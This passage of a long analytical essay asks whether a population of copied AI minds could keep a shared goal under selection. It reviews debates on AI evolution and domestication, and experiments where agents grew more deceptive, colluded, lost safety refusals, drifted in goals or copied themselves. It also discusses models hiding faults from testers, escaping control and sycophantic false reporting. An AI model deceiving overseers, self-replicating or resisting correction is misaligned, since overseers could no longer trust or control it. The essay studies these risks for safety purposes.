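But contracts need someone to enforce them. A copy that changes its mind after fifty minutes will try to escape unless someone prevents it, and no court can enforce a contract between two hostile powers. Hanson's argument is therefore strong within a well-governed economy but does little to answer the example of the war. Shulman could also reply that at subsistence wages even a small remaining advantage would be decisive.

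That reply works only if minds can be made more loyal without losing much else. Hanson pointed out that genetic and cultural evolution have long been shaping human minds to fit into loyal teams. Making them more loyal would probably weaken other traits, such as mental agility. Nobody has measured either the advantage or the loss in minds of this kind, so it is unclear which is larger.

### From a team to a civilization

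Hanson also drew on history, arguing that values are more uniform within a brain than within a family or a species, and more uniform within a team or firm than within a nation. Successful organizations often enforce loyalty on a small scale but achieve much less of it on a large one. Even if more sharing of values turned out to be worthwhile on balance, he wrote, this would imply only that groups with shared values should be somewhat larger than they are now, not that one of them should cover the world.

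This objection applies to the extension of Shulman's argument to a whole civilization and barely affects the mechanism itself. Hanson conceded this in a note he added to the post. He wrote that workers who do the same range of tasks would probably all be copies of one intensively trained upload, and would find it easier to agree on values.

The historical pattern is also weaker evidence about copies than about people, because no nation has ever consisted of copies of one mind. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), a short essay on artificial general intelligence, argues that companies stop growing partly because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Much of that cost comes from differences in what people want, which lead them to monitor each other, hide information and pursue their own careers. A company run by copies with the same aims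 would avoid almost all of this cost and could grow much larger. A country might even put its entire economy under copies of one AI to outcompete its neighbours.

Other limits on firm size would remain. *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts much larger firms but argues that a single giant one isn't inevitable. A firm's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses now provide, and a company that grows too large can drift away from what its customers want. Copies can also be entirely loyal to one another without being loyal to the people they work for. The essay predicts a sharper conflict between the copies who run the firm and its shareholders, who would know far less than the copies.

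In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes considerable unity within a clan, his term for all the copies of one original human. Uploads trust their clans more than people today trust their families or even identical twins. But about a thousand clans earn most of the wages, they favour their own members, and their shifting coalitions may dominate the politics of firms and cities.

The malaria civilization would be a single clan, since every mind in it descends from the same original. Hanson's account of rival clans therefore gives no reason to expect it to split. If it does split, the cause has to be differences that arise among the copies, which are the subject of his last major objection.

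### Whether values can be separated from skills

Hanson read Shulman as assuming that a mind's values fit into a small, unchanging file, which every part of a very large mind could use with almost no extra effort. Hanson thought it far from obvious that values can be separated neatly from the rest of a mind. As parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort.

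The objection counts against a large mind whose parts develop separately, but it has little force against short-lived copies of a whole mind. Copying the lawyer's whole mind copies its values too, so nobody has to locate them. Deleting a copy removes any change in that copy's values.

The difficulty returns when the group wants to keep what its copies have learned. Suppose one malaria mind spends a year negotiating drug prices with governments and becomes better at it than any other. If the group makes this copy its new stored mind, the group keeps the skill, along with any fondness for power the copy acquired. If values were stored separately from skills, the group could restore the original values and keep the new skill. Otherwise it has to trust its loyalty tests or discard a year of learning. Hanson thought a group that kept to a single version would innovate much less. Shulman's training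 programme would face this choice in every generation, because the copies that perform best become the next template, and a mind can perform well for reasons that have nothing to do with malaria.

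## The view that control over copying decides the outcome

In Shulman's training programme, a group decides which of its copies becomes the next template, whereas in Hanson's labour market lenders and uploads make their own deliberate choices and nobody decides for the whole population. Between 2023 and 2026, several philosophers, biologists and AI researchers argued about how much that difference matters. They mostly asked whether commercial AI systems would turn against people, but who controls copying matters just as much to a population of copies that wants to keep a shared goal.

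### Competition as natural selection

The dispute began with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, in which the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) argued that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He reasoned that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition between companies and between armies may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. By selfish he means that a system behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An AI that takes over a person's job can count as selfish even if it has no concept of a person.

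Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a competitor tells its own AI not to get caught breaking the law. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also profit from illegal acts that go undetected. Other companies imitate the more successful system, so the stricter instruction becomes rarer, even if most people in the industry would have preferred it. Hendrycks makes a similar argument about shutdown. If a company depends on an AI for its daily operations, its staff will hesitate to switch it off, so it will outlast an AI that is easy to remove.

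Armies face a harsher form of the same pressure. In Hendrycks's example, commanders who think they face certain defeat unless they give their weapons more autonomy may well do so, even if they see a 10% chance of losing control of the weapons.

In all these cases people do the choosing, which biologists would call artificial selection. Hendrycks considers the distinction between artificial and natural selection in an appendix and finds it unhelpful. He argues that people nominally in charge have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices reflect the competition more than their own values. He concludes that nearly all industrial AI development could be described as natural selection.

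AIs could be selfish in Hendrycks's sense and still be perfectly united. He often calls AIs selfish even when they are altruistic towards one another, as long as they aren't altruistic towards people, and he expects kinship to make AIs favour their own kind. A shared goal is in danger when copies compete with each other. If the malaria project gave more hardware to whichever teams reported the best results, a team that exaggerated would gain copies that would otherwise have gone to a team that didn't.

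### Dogs and airliners

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. In their view, Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that AIs will evolve, but his conclusion about selfishness holds only for blind selection, in which nobody with foresight decides which individuals reproduce.

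Boudry and Friederich call the alternative domestication and define it by control over reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. AI models are fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. An AI would "go feral" if it began copying itself without human supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that many generations of competition among feral AIs could produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

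Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Breeders have also made some dogs vicious on purpose, and an army could breed AIs to be as lethal as possible. Control over copying lets the breeder's wishes decide the outcome, so it helps only if the breeder wants the right thing and can recognise it.

Boudry and Friederich use the history of aviation to answer the point about competition. Airlines have competed hard for decades while flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Competition need not favor recklessness, because what it favors depends on what customers, courts and regulators reward.

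This is a good reply to the claim that competition by itself erodes safety, but it depends on the public finding out about failures. Passengers can know that a plane has crashed without understanding jet engines, whereas an AI that breaks the law without getting caught leaves its owner with a good record.

A selfish AI might also work out what its breeders were looking for and behave well until they released it. Boudry and Friederich object that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and selecting against the trait. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

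Hendrycks gives a partial answer in his paper. In a large population of AIs, a few may by chance be able to hide their faults. Developers shut down the systems whose faults they can see, so the ones that hide them become more common. He compares this to Volkswagen, which installed software that made its cars run more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. The argument isn't circular, because the process starts from ordinary variation. But it requires developers to keep missing the same trait, since a developer who discovers it can discard the whole lineage.

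### Selection to please

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the pressures shaping AI make it submissive and even sycophantic rather than selfish. Organisms care about their own survival because natural selection removed those that didn't act to protect it. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes, for example, spits out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. AI systems have no such history. If the power fails in a data centre, the staff restore it without the AI's help. Users keep the technologies that serve their purposes, and developers train language models on human feedback, which strengthens the responses that people like.

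He worries about the effects of this flattery. Some chatbots have encouraged people's paranoid or suicidal thinking, and he reports that some users developed psychosis or killed themselves as a result.

These cases also weaken the reassuring part of his argument, because an AI can please people without serving them. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI spread. A malaria mind that depended on a manager's approval might report that infection rates were falling without ever having checked them. It would have no wish to dominate anyone, but selection for such minds could still replace the goal of reducing malaria with the goal of producing reports that the manager likes.

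### Breeding for intelligence

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller and two colleagues drew a similar distinction. In breeder scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment, as it does among the self-copying programs in the digital world Tierra. But the three were less confident than Boudry and Friederich that a breeder would stay in control.

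Their main reason is that AI developers select for intelligence, the trait that largely explains why people can control other animals. Each success therefore reduces the developers' advantage over the AIs. Farmers, by contrast, have bred animals and plants for fur, milk and bigger ears of corn, none of which helps a cow or a corn plant escape. Thousands of years of breeding made farm animals easier to control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Breeding AIs for intelligence should instead make them better at deceiving people and escaping. Manipulation may not even require great intelligence, since the rabies virus has none and still manipulates the mammals it infects.

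In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Developers have been selecting them for playing strength for decades. They now far surpass the best grandmasters but have become no harder to control. He argues that a desire for dominance doesn't come with cognitive ability; someone has to program it, or it has to arise through thousands of generations of blind selection.

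The example does show that great ability in one field can exist without ambition. But a chess program can't reason about the people who run it or how they choose its successors, and Müller and colleagues are worried about systems that can. In their later reply to Boudry, they added that usefulness trades off against controllability. An assistant that can spend money and start other programs without asking is more useful than one that can't, and harder to stop. This tradeoff doesn't arise with a chess program, because nobody gains by letting it do anything except play chess. Boudry still has a point about motives, since greater intelligence makes escape easier without giving a mind any reason to attempt it. The danger therefore requires a motive from somewhere else, such as a goal that the breeder's tests missed.

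The two sides also disagree about how close current research has come to an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues discuss the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. It selects one, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result. They see it as a small step toward open-ended evolution, partly because the agents also get better at improving themselves. Boudry replies that this is breeding, because people set the coding tests that largely determine which agents become parents.

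### One breeder or many

Müller and colleagues also object, in a passage that Boudry quotes, that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. Anyone can copy and alter an open-weights model, whose files are free to download. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then choose the versions that hold users' attention or evade filters, and adversaries may prefer those most useful for attacks. This later selection can undo the company's work. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than farming, and they recommend central human control over all AI reproduction.

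Boudry replies that domestication has usually involved many breeders. Thousands of medieval farmers developed crops and dogs without a common plan, and they often selected unconsciously. Because breeders want different things, he expects them to produce many kinds of AI, which makes it less likely that all AIs converge on selfishness. An AI that a criminal breeds for fraud serves the criminal's purposes, much as addictive cigarettes make money for tobacco companies.

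His argument requires the breeders' preferences to differ in the ways that matter. If nearly every buyer wants an AI that makes money, thousands of independent buyers will select for the same traits, which is what Hendrycks fears.

Even if Boudry is right about selfishness, having many breeders is bad for unity. Dogs vary so much because people bred them for different purposes. Suppose the malaria project let its fundraising office and its laboratory each decide which copies to keep. After many rounds, the office might have minds that care most about donors, and the laboratory might have minds that care most about publishing results. Every copy would still be domesticated, but the project would have lost its shared goal.

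This could happen under a single authority. Hendrycks recalls that in 2010 the US Department of Agriculture ran a campaign urging Americans to eat more cheese while another federal agency urged them to eat less saturated fat. If such agencies chose their staff from copies that had done well in earlier campaigns, later copies could inherit the disagreement.

It may also be hard to tell whether a system has a breeder. Suppose a company's AI proposes which variants to keep, and a manager approves the list every week without reading it. The manager formally controls reproduction, but she no longer sets the selection criteria. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They want risk assessments to examine the whole system around a model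 as well as the model's abilities.

### What tests of behaviour miss

Boudry condensed his argument into a commentary, which the same journal published in July 2026 with a short reply. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even while people control every copy. As AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by what they visibly do (their "phenotype"), and may therefore miss rare catastrophic failures.

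Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a fault appears in one situation out of a million. A breeder who tests for it in 10,000 situations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If a million copies then go to work and each faces one situation a day, the fault will appear about once a day.

In his later essay *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that breeders have always worked this way. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. He and Friederich had already acknowledged that such breeding sometimes goes wrong, as when potato varieties unexpectedly turned poisonous.

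Unlike a poisonous potato, a faulty digital mind might reproduce itself. If the rare fault is unauthorised self-copying, one missed case may be enough to end the breeder's monopoly on copying. AI models have already copied themselves in tests. Müller and colleagues say that evolution didn't cause this behaviour, but that the behaviour could allow a breeder scenario to turn into an ecosystem. For evolution to follow, the escaped copies would also have to vary and pass on their differences. Breeders who tried to destroy them would be selecting for the ones that are hardest to find.

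Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about deception. They think AI systems already deceive people and could use this to gain leverage over them. Boudry replies that deception in biology requires something at stake. A moth's false markings spread because moths that fool predators leave more offspring, whereas a deployed language model gains no descendants by misleading a user. He regards deceptive answers as imitations of the human writing in the model's training data, and says laboratories respond to them by retraining.

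Boudry's point is reasonable for a model already in use. But during development, the laboratory uses test results to help decide which version to keep and build on. A version that misleads the testers can therefore leave more descendants than an honest one, whatever it does or doesn't want. Retraining removes only the deception the laboratory notices.

The two sides disagree less about policy than about theory. Müller and colleagues call for immediate regulation because the worst outcome could be the collapse of human society. Boudry distrusts general appeals to precaution. He points out that several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

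### When the breeder is a copy

In most of these arguments the breeder is a person or a company, but in a civilization of digital minds it would be an AI or a group of copies. Boudry and Friederich briefly consider AIs that direct their own development, and see no reason to think these AIs would choose more blindly than we do. They ask why minds far more intelligent than people would submit to bumbling, unguided evolution when they could design their successors. Foresight makes selection non-blind, and a malaria mind could have plenty of it.

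A united population without rivals would also escape the pressure that Hendrycks describes, because nobody would force it to copy its most competitive members. He accepts that unprecedented coordination could thwart natural selection. If the population has rivals, its breeder faces the same pressure as the company whose competitor tells its AI not to get caught.

Unlike the dogs a breeder selects, a malaria mind that passes every test might become one of the minds that set the tests. Suppose a council of 100 copies decides which minds to copy, and each member names one successor before it retires. One member secretly values computing power above fighting malaria, and so do 1% of the candidates. The 99 loyal members can't detect this, so on average they name about one such candidate between them. If the disloyal member can recognise its own kind and names another, the next council will have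 about two disloyal members. If nothing else changes, the expected number of disloyal members reaches half the council after 68 rounds. If the disloyal member chose as blindly as the others, the expected number would stay at one.

The disloyal minds spread because they inherit a preference about whom to copy. No member of this council is careless, and the disloyal minds are no better at their work than the others. In reality the process would probably be faster, because a partly disloyal council would also copy more disloyal minds into the pool of candidates.

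The civilization could prevent this by restarting the same stored council members each time instead of replacing them with minds from the population. Selection among the working copies would then not affect the council. But if the council breeds the others for intelligence, it will eventually have to judge minds that are more intelligent than its own members, which is the problem that Müller and colleagues raised about people. Replacing the members with improved minds would close that gap but expose the council to selection again. To avoid both problems, the civilization would have to stop making its minds more intelligent or find a way to check them that doesn't depend on outwitting them.

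An AI breeder might be better than people at such checks. Hendrycks suggests using neural networks to inspect the inner workings of other neural networks, and a council that could read goals directly from a stored file wouldn't have to infer them from behaviour. He also suggests an AI "Leviathan", a coalition of AIs that restrains any member or outsider that tries to seize power. It would work only while no single AI was stronger than all the others combined. Its members might also collude, though he imagines they would have differing goals, which would make collusion harder.

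A council of copies would lack that safeguard, and its members would probably share the same blind spots. If a hundred copies restart from the same file, a candidate that can fool one can probably fool them all. The council could reduce this risk by including minds with different training and experience, but it would then have to make sure those minds still wanted the same thing.

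## Where lasting differences between copies would come from

The malaria minds all descend from one original, so any difference that selection could act on has to arise after copying. Storage errors would cause almost none of these differences, so nearly all would come from experience or deliberate changes. Whether the next copy inherits a difference depends on where in the mind it is stored and which files the operators copy.

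Copying a running upload copies the whole mind, but today's AI agents are made of separate parts. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) distinguishes the underlying model, the text of its instructions and memories, its tools, and the architecture that connects them. Operators can copy some of these parts without the others, so a change that copies inherit in one project may be lost in another.

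### What the next copy inherits

Instructions are the easiest part to change. An AI agent usually reads a text called a system prompt before it does anything else, and every agent started from the same prompt inherits all of it. If the malaria project's fundraising office adds a line about keeping donors happy, every agent it later starts from that prompt will have the line, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

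Copies also inherit memories if the operators copy the memory files. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that nothing dilutes this inheritance. After many generations, an agent could carry traces of every group of users its ancestors served.

Memories can also make agents more distinct over time. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks without assigning them tasks. Each agent kept files about who it was and how it should act, read them whenever it woke up, and could rewrite them. The researchers measured how easily they could tell the agents apart by the content of what each one wrote when nobody had messaged it. This was nearly impossible in early April, became much easier by mid-May, and stayed fairly easy through June. The agents weren't exact copies, since they ran on four different models, and the researchers changed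 the system during the run, including by removing an instruction not to pursue self-preservation. But the different models probably don't explain the whole result, because the agents were so hard to tell apart at first.

Hanson suggested that copies might also differ on purpose. He wrote that identical twins who live together differ much more than twins reared apart, and that an upload in a family of a million copies should try even harder to be different, including in her values. He gave no source for the claim about twins. If he is right, the size of a family of copies would itself create variation. The OpenLife agents showed the opposite pattern. They remained hard to tell apart in their shared chat and differed mainly in what they wrote on their own. But they had no reason to feel like one of a million, so this is weak evidence about uploads. Hanson's idea also applies only to copies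 that live long enough to compare themselves with each other, which excludes a copy that answers one legal question and accepts deletion.

Learned skills can pass to a new agent almost intact. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, used 56 small puzzle worlds with hidden rules to compare a single agent that played eight times and remembered everything with chains of eight agents that each played once and handed on what they had learned. A fresh agent with the complete record did about as well as the agent that had lived through it. When each agent could leave only a 300-character note, the chain lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent had learned, depending on the model. In one model's notes, a wrong statement reappeared in the next note 60% of the time, and the next writer corrected it only 16% of the time. A project that passed on its goal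 through such notes would add variation at every step, so it would do better to keep the goal in a fixed text.

Retraining changes the model itself, and every copy of the new version inherits the result, which may include unintended traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, and its output sometimes showed a fondness for cats, although the training data never mentioned them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the second model can also pick up related traits. The effect may not be general, since the first paper attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of the whole model.

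Models can also change when they train on tasks they set themselves. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested several such models and found that all of them became less safe. Safety declined gradually in two models they followed over 200 training steps. It fell even when the practice material contained nothing harmful, and extra safety training afterwards restored only part of it.

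Merging combines several versions into one, and copies of the merged version inherit the mixture. A merged version could have one team's bargaining skill and another team's fondness for publicity, but merging identical copies produces nothing new. A project that regularly merged all its copies would reduce the differences among them. Hanson expected uploads to merge only once engineers understood brains well enough to modify them substantially. For present systems, Rana and Singh want developers to keep lineage records that cover merges as well as prompts, memories and tools.

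Deliberate redesign can produce the largest differences in a single step. If the designers save the redesign in the stored version, copies inherit it along with its side effects. Shao and colleagues let a program redesign the steps an agent followed, in order to raise its scores on coding tasks. The winning design looked harmless, since it only produced three answers and combined them, but the share of requests for harmful code that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

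### Selection in a simulated market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what selection can do when only the instructions vary. Each population had 20 agents running the same unchanged model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with slightly different system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

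Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) an agent wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". The agents had no access to the market's rules, received no feedback and kept no record of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either.

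Both markets were harsh at first. An agent that got 37% of its answers right lost an average of 215 units per round in the market where errors cost 500, and one that wrote 310 tokens lost 210 in the market where tokens cost money. Either would typically go bankrupt in about five rounds. To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens in the second.

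The researchers also ran a neutral condition without money. Each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. They ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| | Fined for errors | Charged for tokens | Neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
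| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of the final population | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy in the neutral condition rose to 67% without any selection. This could be chance, since there were only ten runs, or the model may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, which leads agents to work more carefully. In the Price equation, that would be change between parent and offspring. The effect of selection is therefore the gap between each market and the neutral condition. The gap in accuracy was statistically significant in both markets, and so was the fall in token use in the market where tokens cost money. The rise in token use in the market where errors cost money could have come from rewriting alone.

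In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral runs, although chance alone eliminated about two thirds of the founding lineages there.

For a shared goal, the most important result is that accuracy collapsed in the market where tokens cost money. That market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy. Accuracy fell because the model gets more sums right when it writes out its working, and the surviving prompts discouraged this. One included "You are a silent calculator", and another "Silence is mandatory".

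Concern about malaria could disappear in the same way. Suppose the minds that care most about malaria also check infection figures twice, which takes extra computing time. An operator who copies the minds that use the least computing time would then select against that concern without knowing it. A goal that has no direct effect on copying can still decline if the minds that hold it also tend to have a habit that uses more computing time.

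Still, the experiment changed how agents worked, not what they were trying to achieve. It used one model and one kind of task, and the researchers wrote the rule that decided which agents were copied. The most important limitation for the question about exact copies is that the researchers also supplied the variation, by having the model rewrite the prompt for each new agent. If they had copied the successful prompts word for word, selection could only have chosen among the 20 original prompts, and evolution would have stopped once one took over.

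### Agents that change themselves

Agents that can edit their own instructions or memories can come to differ without an experimenter changing them. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts in 50 invented business situations. The client saw only what the bidders said about themselves, while a separate auditor knew what each could do. After a bidding session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

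When nobody had told the agents whether they could lie, GPT-5's success rate rose from 6% to 48% after it revised its instructions, and the share of its turns containing a deception rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models changed in the same direction. When the researchers told agents to favour honesty in their revisions, two of the models deceived in only about 40% of their turns but made more false claims per session.

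The agents rewrote their instructions only once, and every model lied in at least 84% of sessions before the rewrite, so competition intensified an existing tendency to lie. But an operator who then copied the winning bidders along with their new instructions would copy that tendency too.

Memory can have a similar effect without anyone rewriting the instructions. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through ordinary software problems three times and write down the strategies it had learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% when given its strategies. Telling it to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

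In another experiment, a customer service agent went through 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds bring good ratings, and by round 60 its record on the safety tests had suddenly collapsed. If two copies had been doing this job and only one had met that customer, they would have behaved differently from then on. In a related test of seven models, the bad behaviour appeared only when the models had memories of what had succeeded before. Starting a new agent without the memory file would therefore remove the behaviour, while copying the file to another agent would pass it on.

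Experience can also change a whole group in the same direction. In one experiment in *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), eight agents with the same underlying model chose in each round whether to collude. Colluding paid well if enough agents did it and lost money otherwise, and every agent saw what the others had done. The researchers had trained the model not to collude, but when two or four colluders were enough, collusion became more common over three rounds. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion nearly died out. In one run with a threshold of four, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

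These agents changed their behaviour without diverging, because they all learned from the same history. Copies that share one memory may all change in the same way, which could move the malaria minds away from malaria but would leave few differences for selection to act on. Copies are more likely to diverge if each keeps a private memory.

Han and colleagues also tested how an agent's own successes affect it. They rewarded agents for solving mathematics problems and penalized them for using a coding tool. After a run of easy problems that didn't require the tool, the agents used it less on hard problems that did. In one model that the researchers had specially trained to use the tool, use fell from 57% of hard problems to 17%, and accuracy fell from 59% to 45%. These were small models, and the agent wrongly generalized from the easy problems and gained nothing from the change in the long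 run.

### Whether experience changes goals

A wrong lesson is different from a new goal. Suppose a malaria mind keeps bargaining for computing power long after the project has enough. It may believe that more of it will save more lives, it may be acting out of habit, or it may have a new final goal and want computing power for its own sake. If the behaviour is heritable and leads to more copies, selection will spread it in all three cases. But a mind that still wants to end malaria has a reason to help correct its false belief or bad habit, while a mind with a new final goal has a reason to resist correction.

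An upload's final goals could presumably change with experience, as people's do. Language models are a less clear case. Heylighen argues that they don't separate knowledge from values, because they learn to give answers that are both correct and good. They also choose each step because it seems sensible in context, not only because it serves some overall goal. If he is right, a model that learns new facts while working may also change its values.

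Most tests measure behaviour, so they can't show whether a model has changed its aims or its view of the world. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), for example, compares a model's stated beliefs and chosen actions before and after it has read or discussed something.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether a record passes on a goal. The researchers told agents to maximise the profits of an imaginary investment fund, then sent them messages urging them to put the environment first. Over 30 rounds of trading, an older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted towards the environmental goal, while the newer models, mostly from 2025, kept to the profit goal. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, giving them its full history and the original instructions. Several continued to drift, and only GPT-5-mini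 and GPT-5.1 reliably returned to maximising profit. In a similar experiment about the order in which to treat emergency room patients, most models returned to their original goal.

GPT-4o-mini's successors weren't copies of it, but another experiment gave models their own history. Each model pursued profit for 15 rounds, then the researchers told it to minimise emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it wasn't using extended reasoning. For these two, the record of past behaviour outweighed an explicit statement of the new goal, so copying the right instructions into a new agent may not be enough if it also inherits the old record.

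Some of this drift looks more like confusion or inertia than a new goal. In one version, models that had taken over environmental investments put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the old ones. GPT-5-mini also sometimes fell short of the profit goal until it was explicitly instructed to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held.

A better experiment would start many copies from one stored mind with a clear final goal, such as ending malaria. Some would spend months bargaining for computing power, and others would do laboratory work. The researchers would then offer every copy more computing power in a situation where it clearly wouldn't help end malaria, ideally without the copy realising it was being tested. A copy that wanted computing power only because it believed the power was useful for its goal should turn it down. One acting out of habit might take it but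 stop when someone pointed out the mistake, while one that had come to want computing power as a final goal would keep looking for ways to get it.

The researchers should then copy the changed minds, with and without their memories, and repeat the test on the new copies. This would show whether the change is heritable and where it is stored. They could also repeatedly restart the original from the same saved state and give it the same job. If bargaining changed its goal the same way each time, all the bargainers in a population would shift together. If the outcome varied, even copies with identical jobs would develop different goals.

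## How fast a rival goal would spread

Suppose that experiment showed that one of the bargaining minds really does now want computing power for its own sake, and that its copies inherit the new goal. It might take weeks or centuries for this to matter to the malaria project. Biologists have been calculating such times for about a hundred years, and the simplest calculations need only three numbers: how many extra copies the new minds leave, how often new deviants appear, and how often someone removes them.

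### The Price equation

The most general description of evolutionary change is an equation named after George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in a form equivalent to this:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is any number that describes a mind. In this case it is 1 for a mind that values computing power above malaria and 0 for a loyal one, so the average, z̄, is the rival goal's share of the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over one generation. A mind's relative fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves divided by the population average. Δz is the difference in z between a mind and the average of its own copies, and E is the average over all parent minds.

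The first term measures selection. It is the covariance between fitness and the goal, which is positive when minds with the rival goal leave more copies than the rest. The second term measures changed inheritance, which is how much copies systematically differ from the minds they came from.

Suppose 10% of the minds have the rival goal. They make 1.1 copies each on average and the loyal minds make 1, but 1% of the loyal minds' copies come out with the rival goal. After one generation the rival share is about 11.8%. Selection and changed inheritance each add 0.89 percentage points. A census would show only the total rise, as it would have in the simulated market if the researchers hadn't run a neutral condition. The two causes need different remedies, since removing the copying advantage would stop only the part due to selection, and more faithful copying would stop only the part due to changed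 inheritance.

The equation can't predict anything by itself, because it follows from the definitions of its terms. Critics have compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but points out that a child learning the game needs to know this. In his view, the equation's main use is to define selection. A forecast requires finding the values of w and Δz some other way.

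### From one in a million to half

If a share p of the population has a rival goal with a small copying advantage s, selection raises that share by roughly s × p × (1 − p) each generation. In a population of a billion minds with s at 1%, selection adds only about ten minds with the rival goal per generation when p is one in a million, but 2.5 million when p is 50%.

It is easier to follow the odds, which are the number of minds with the rival goal divided by the number without it. Each generation multiplies the odds by 1 + s. The odds start at about one to a million and reach one to one when the rival goal has half the population, so the number of generations needed is

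ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01) = 13.8 / 0.00995 ≈ 1,390.

The table shows how long a rival goal would take to spread from one in a million minds to half the population, for three sizes of advantage and three generation lengths.

| Copying advantage | Generations | One an hour | One a day | One every three months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 19 months | 38 years | 3,500 years |
| 1% | 1,390 | 58 days | 3.8 years | 350 years |
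| 10% | 145 | 6 days | 5 months | 36 years |

Lo and Zhao consider training cycles for AI models as short as three months. At that pace, a 1% advantage for a rival goal would hardly matter, because developers would redesign the models many times before the goal became common. Restarting an unchanged file every hour doesn't produce a new generation, so hourly generations are realistic only for minds that pass on what they have just learned, such as running uploads or agents whose operators copy their memory files.

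The rise would also be hard to notice. If each generation lasted an hour, the rival goal would stay below 1% of the population for the first 39 days, then reach half in the next 19. For most of the time available to act, an auditor who interviewed a hundred randomly chosen minds would probably find none with the rival goal.

### Why most new goals die out

This arithmetic treats the number of rivals as continuous, which is inaccurate when there is only one. In a population of constant size, each mind leaves one copy on average, and a rival with a 1% advantage leaves 1.01. If copies are made independently, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution, the first rival has a 36% chance of leaving none. If it leaves one or two, each faces nearly the same risk.

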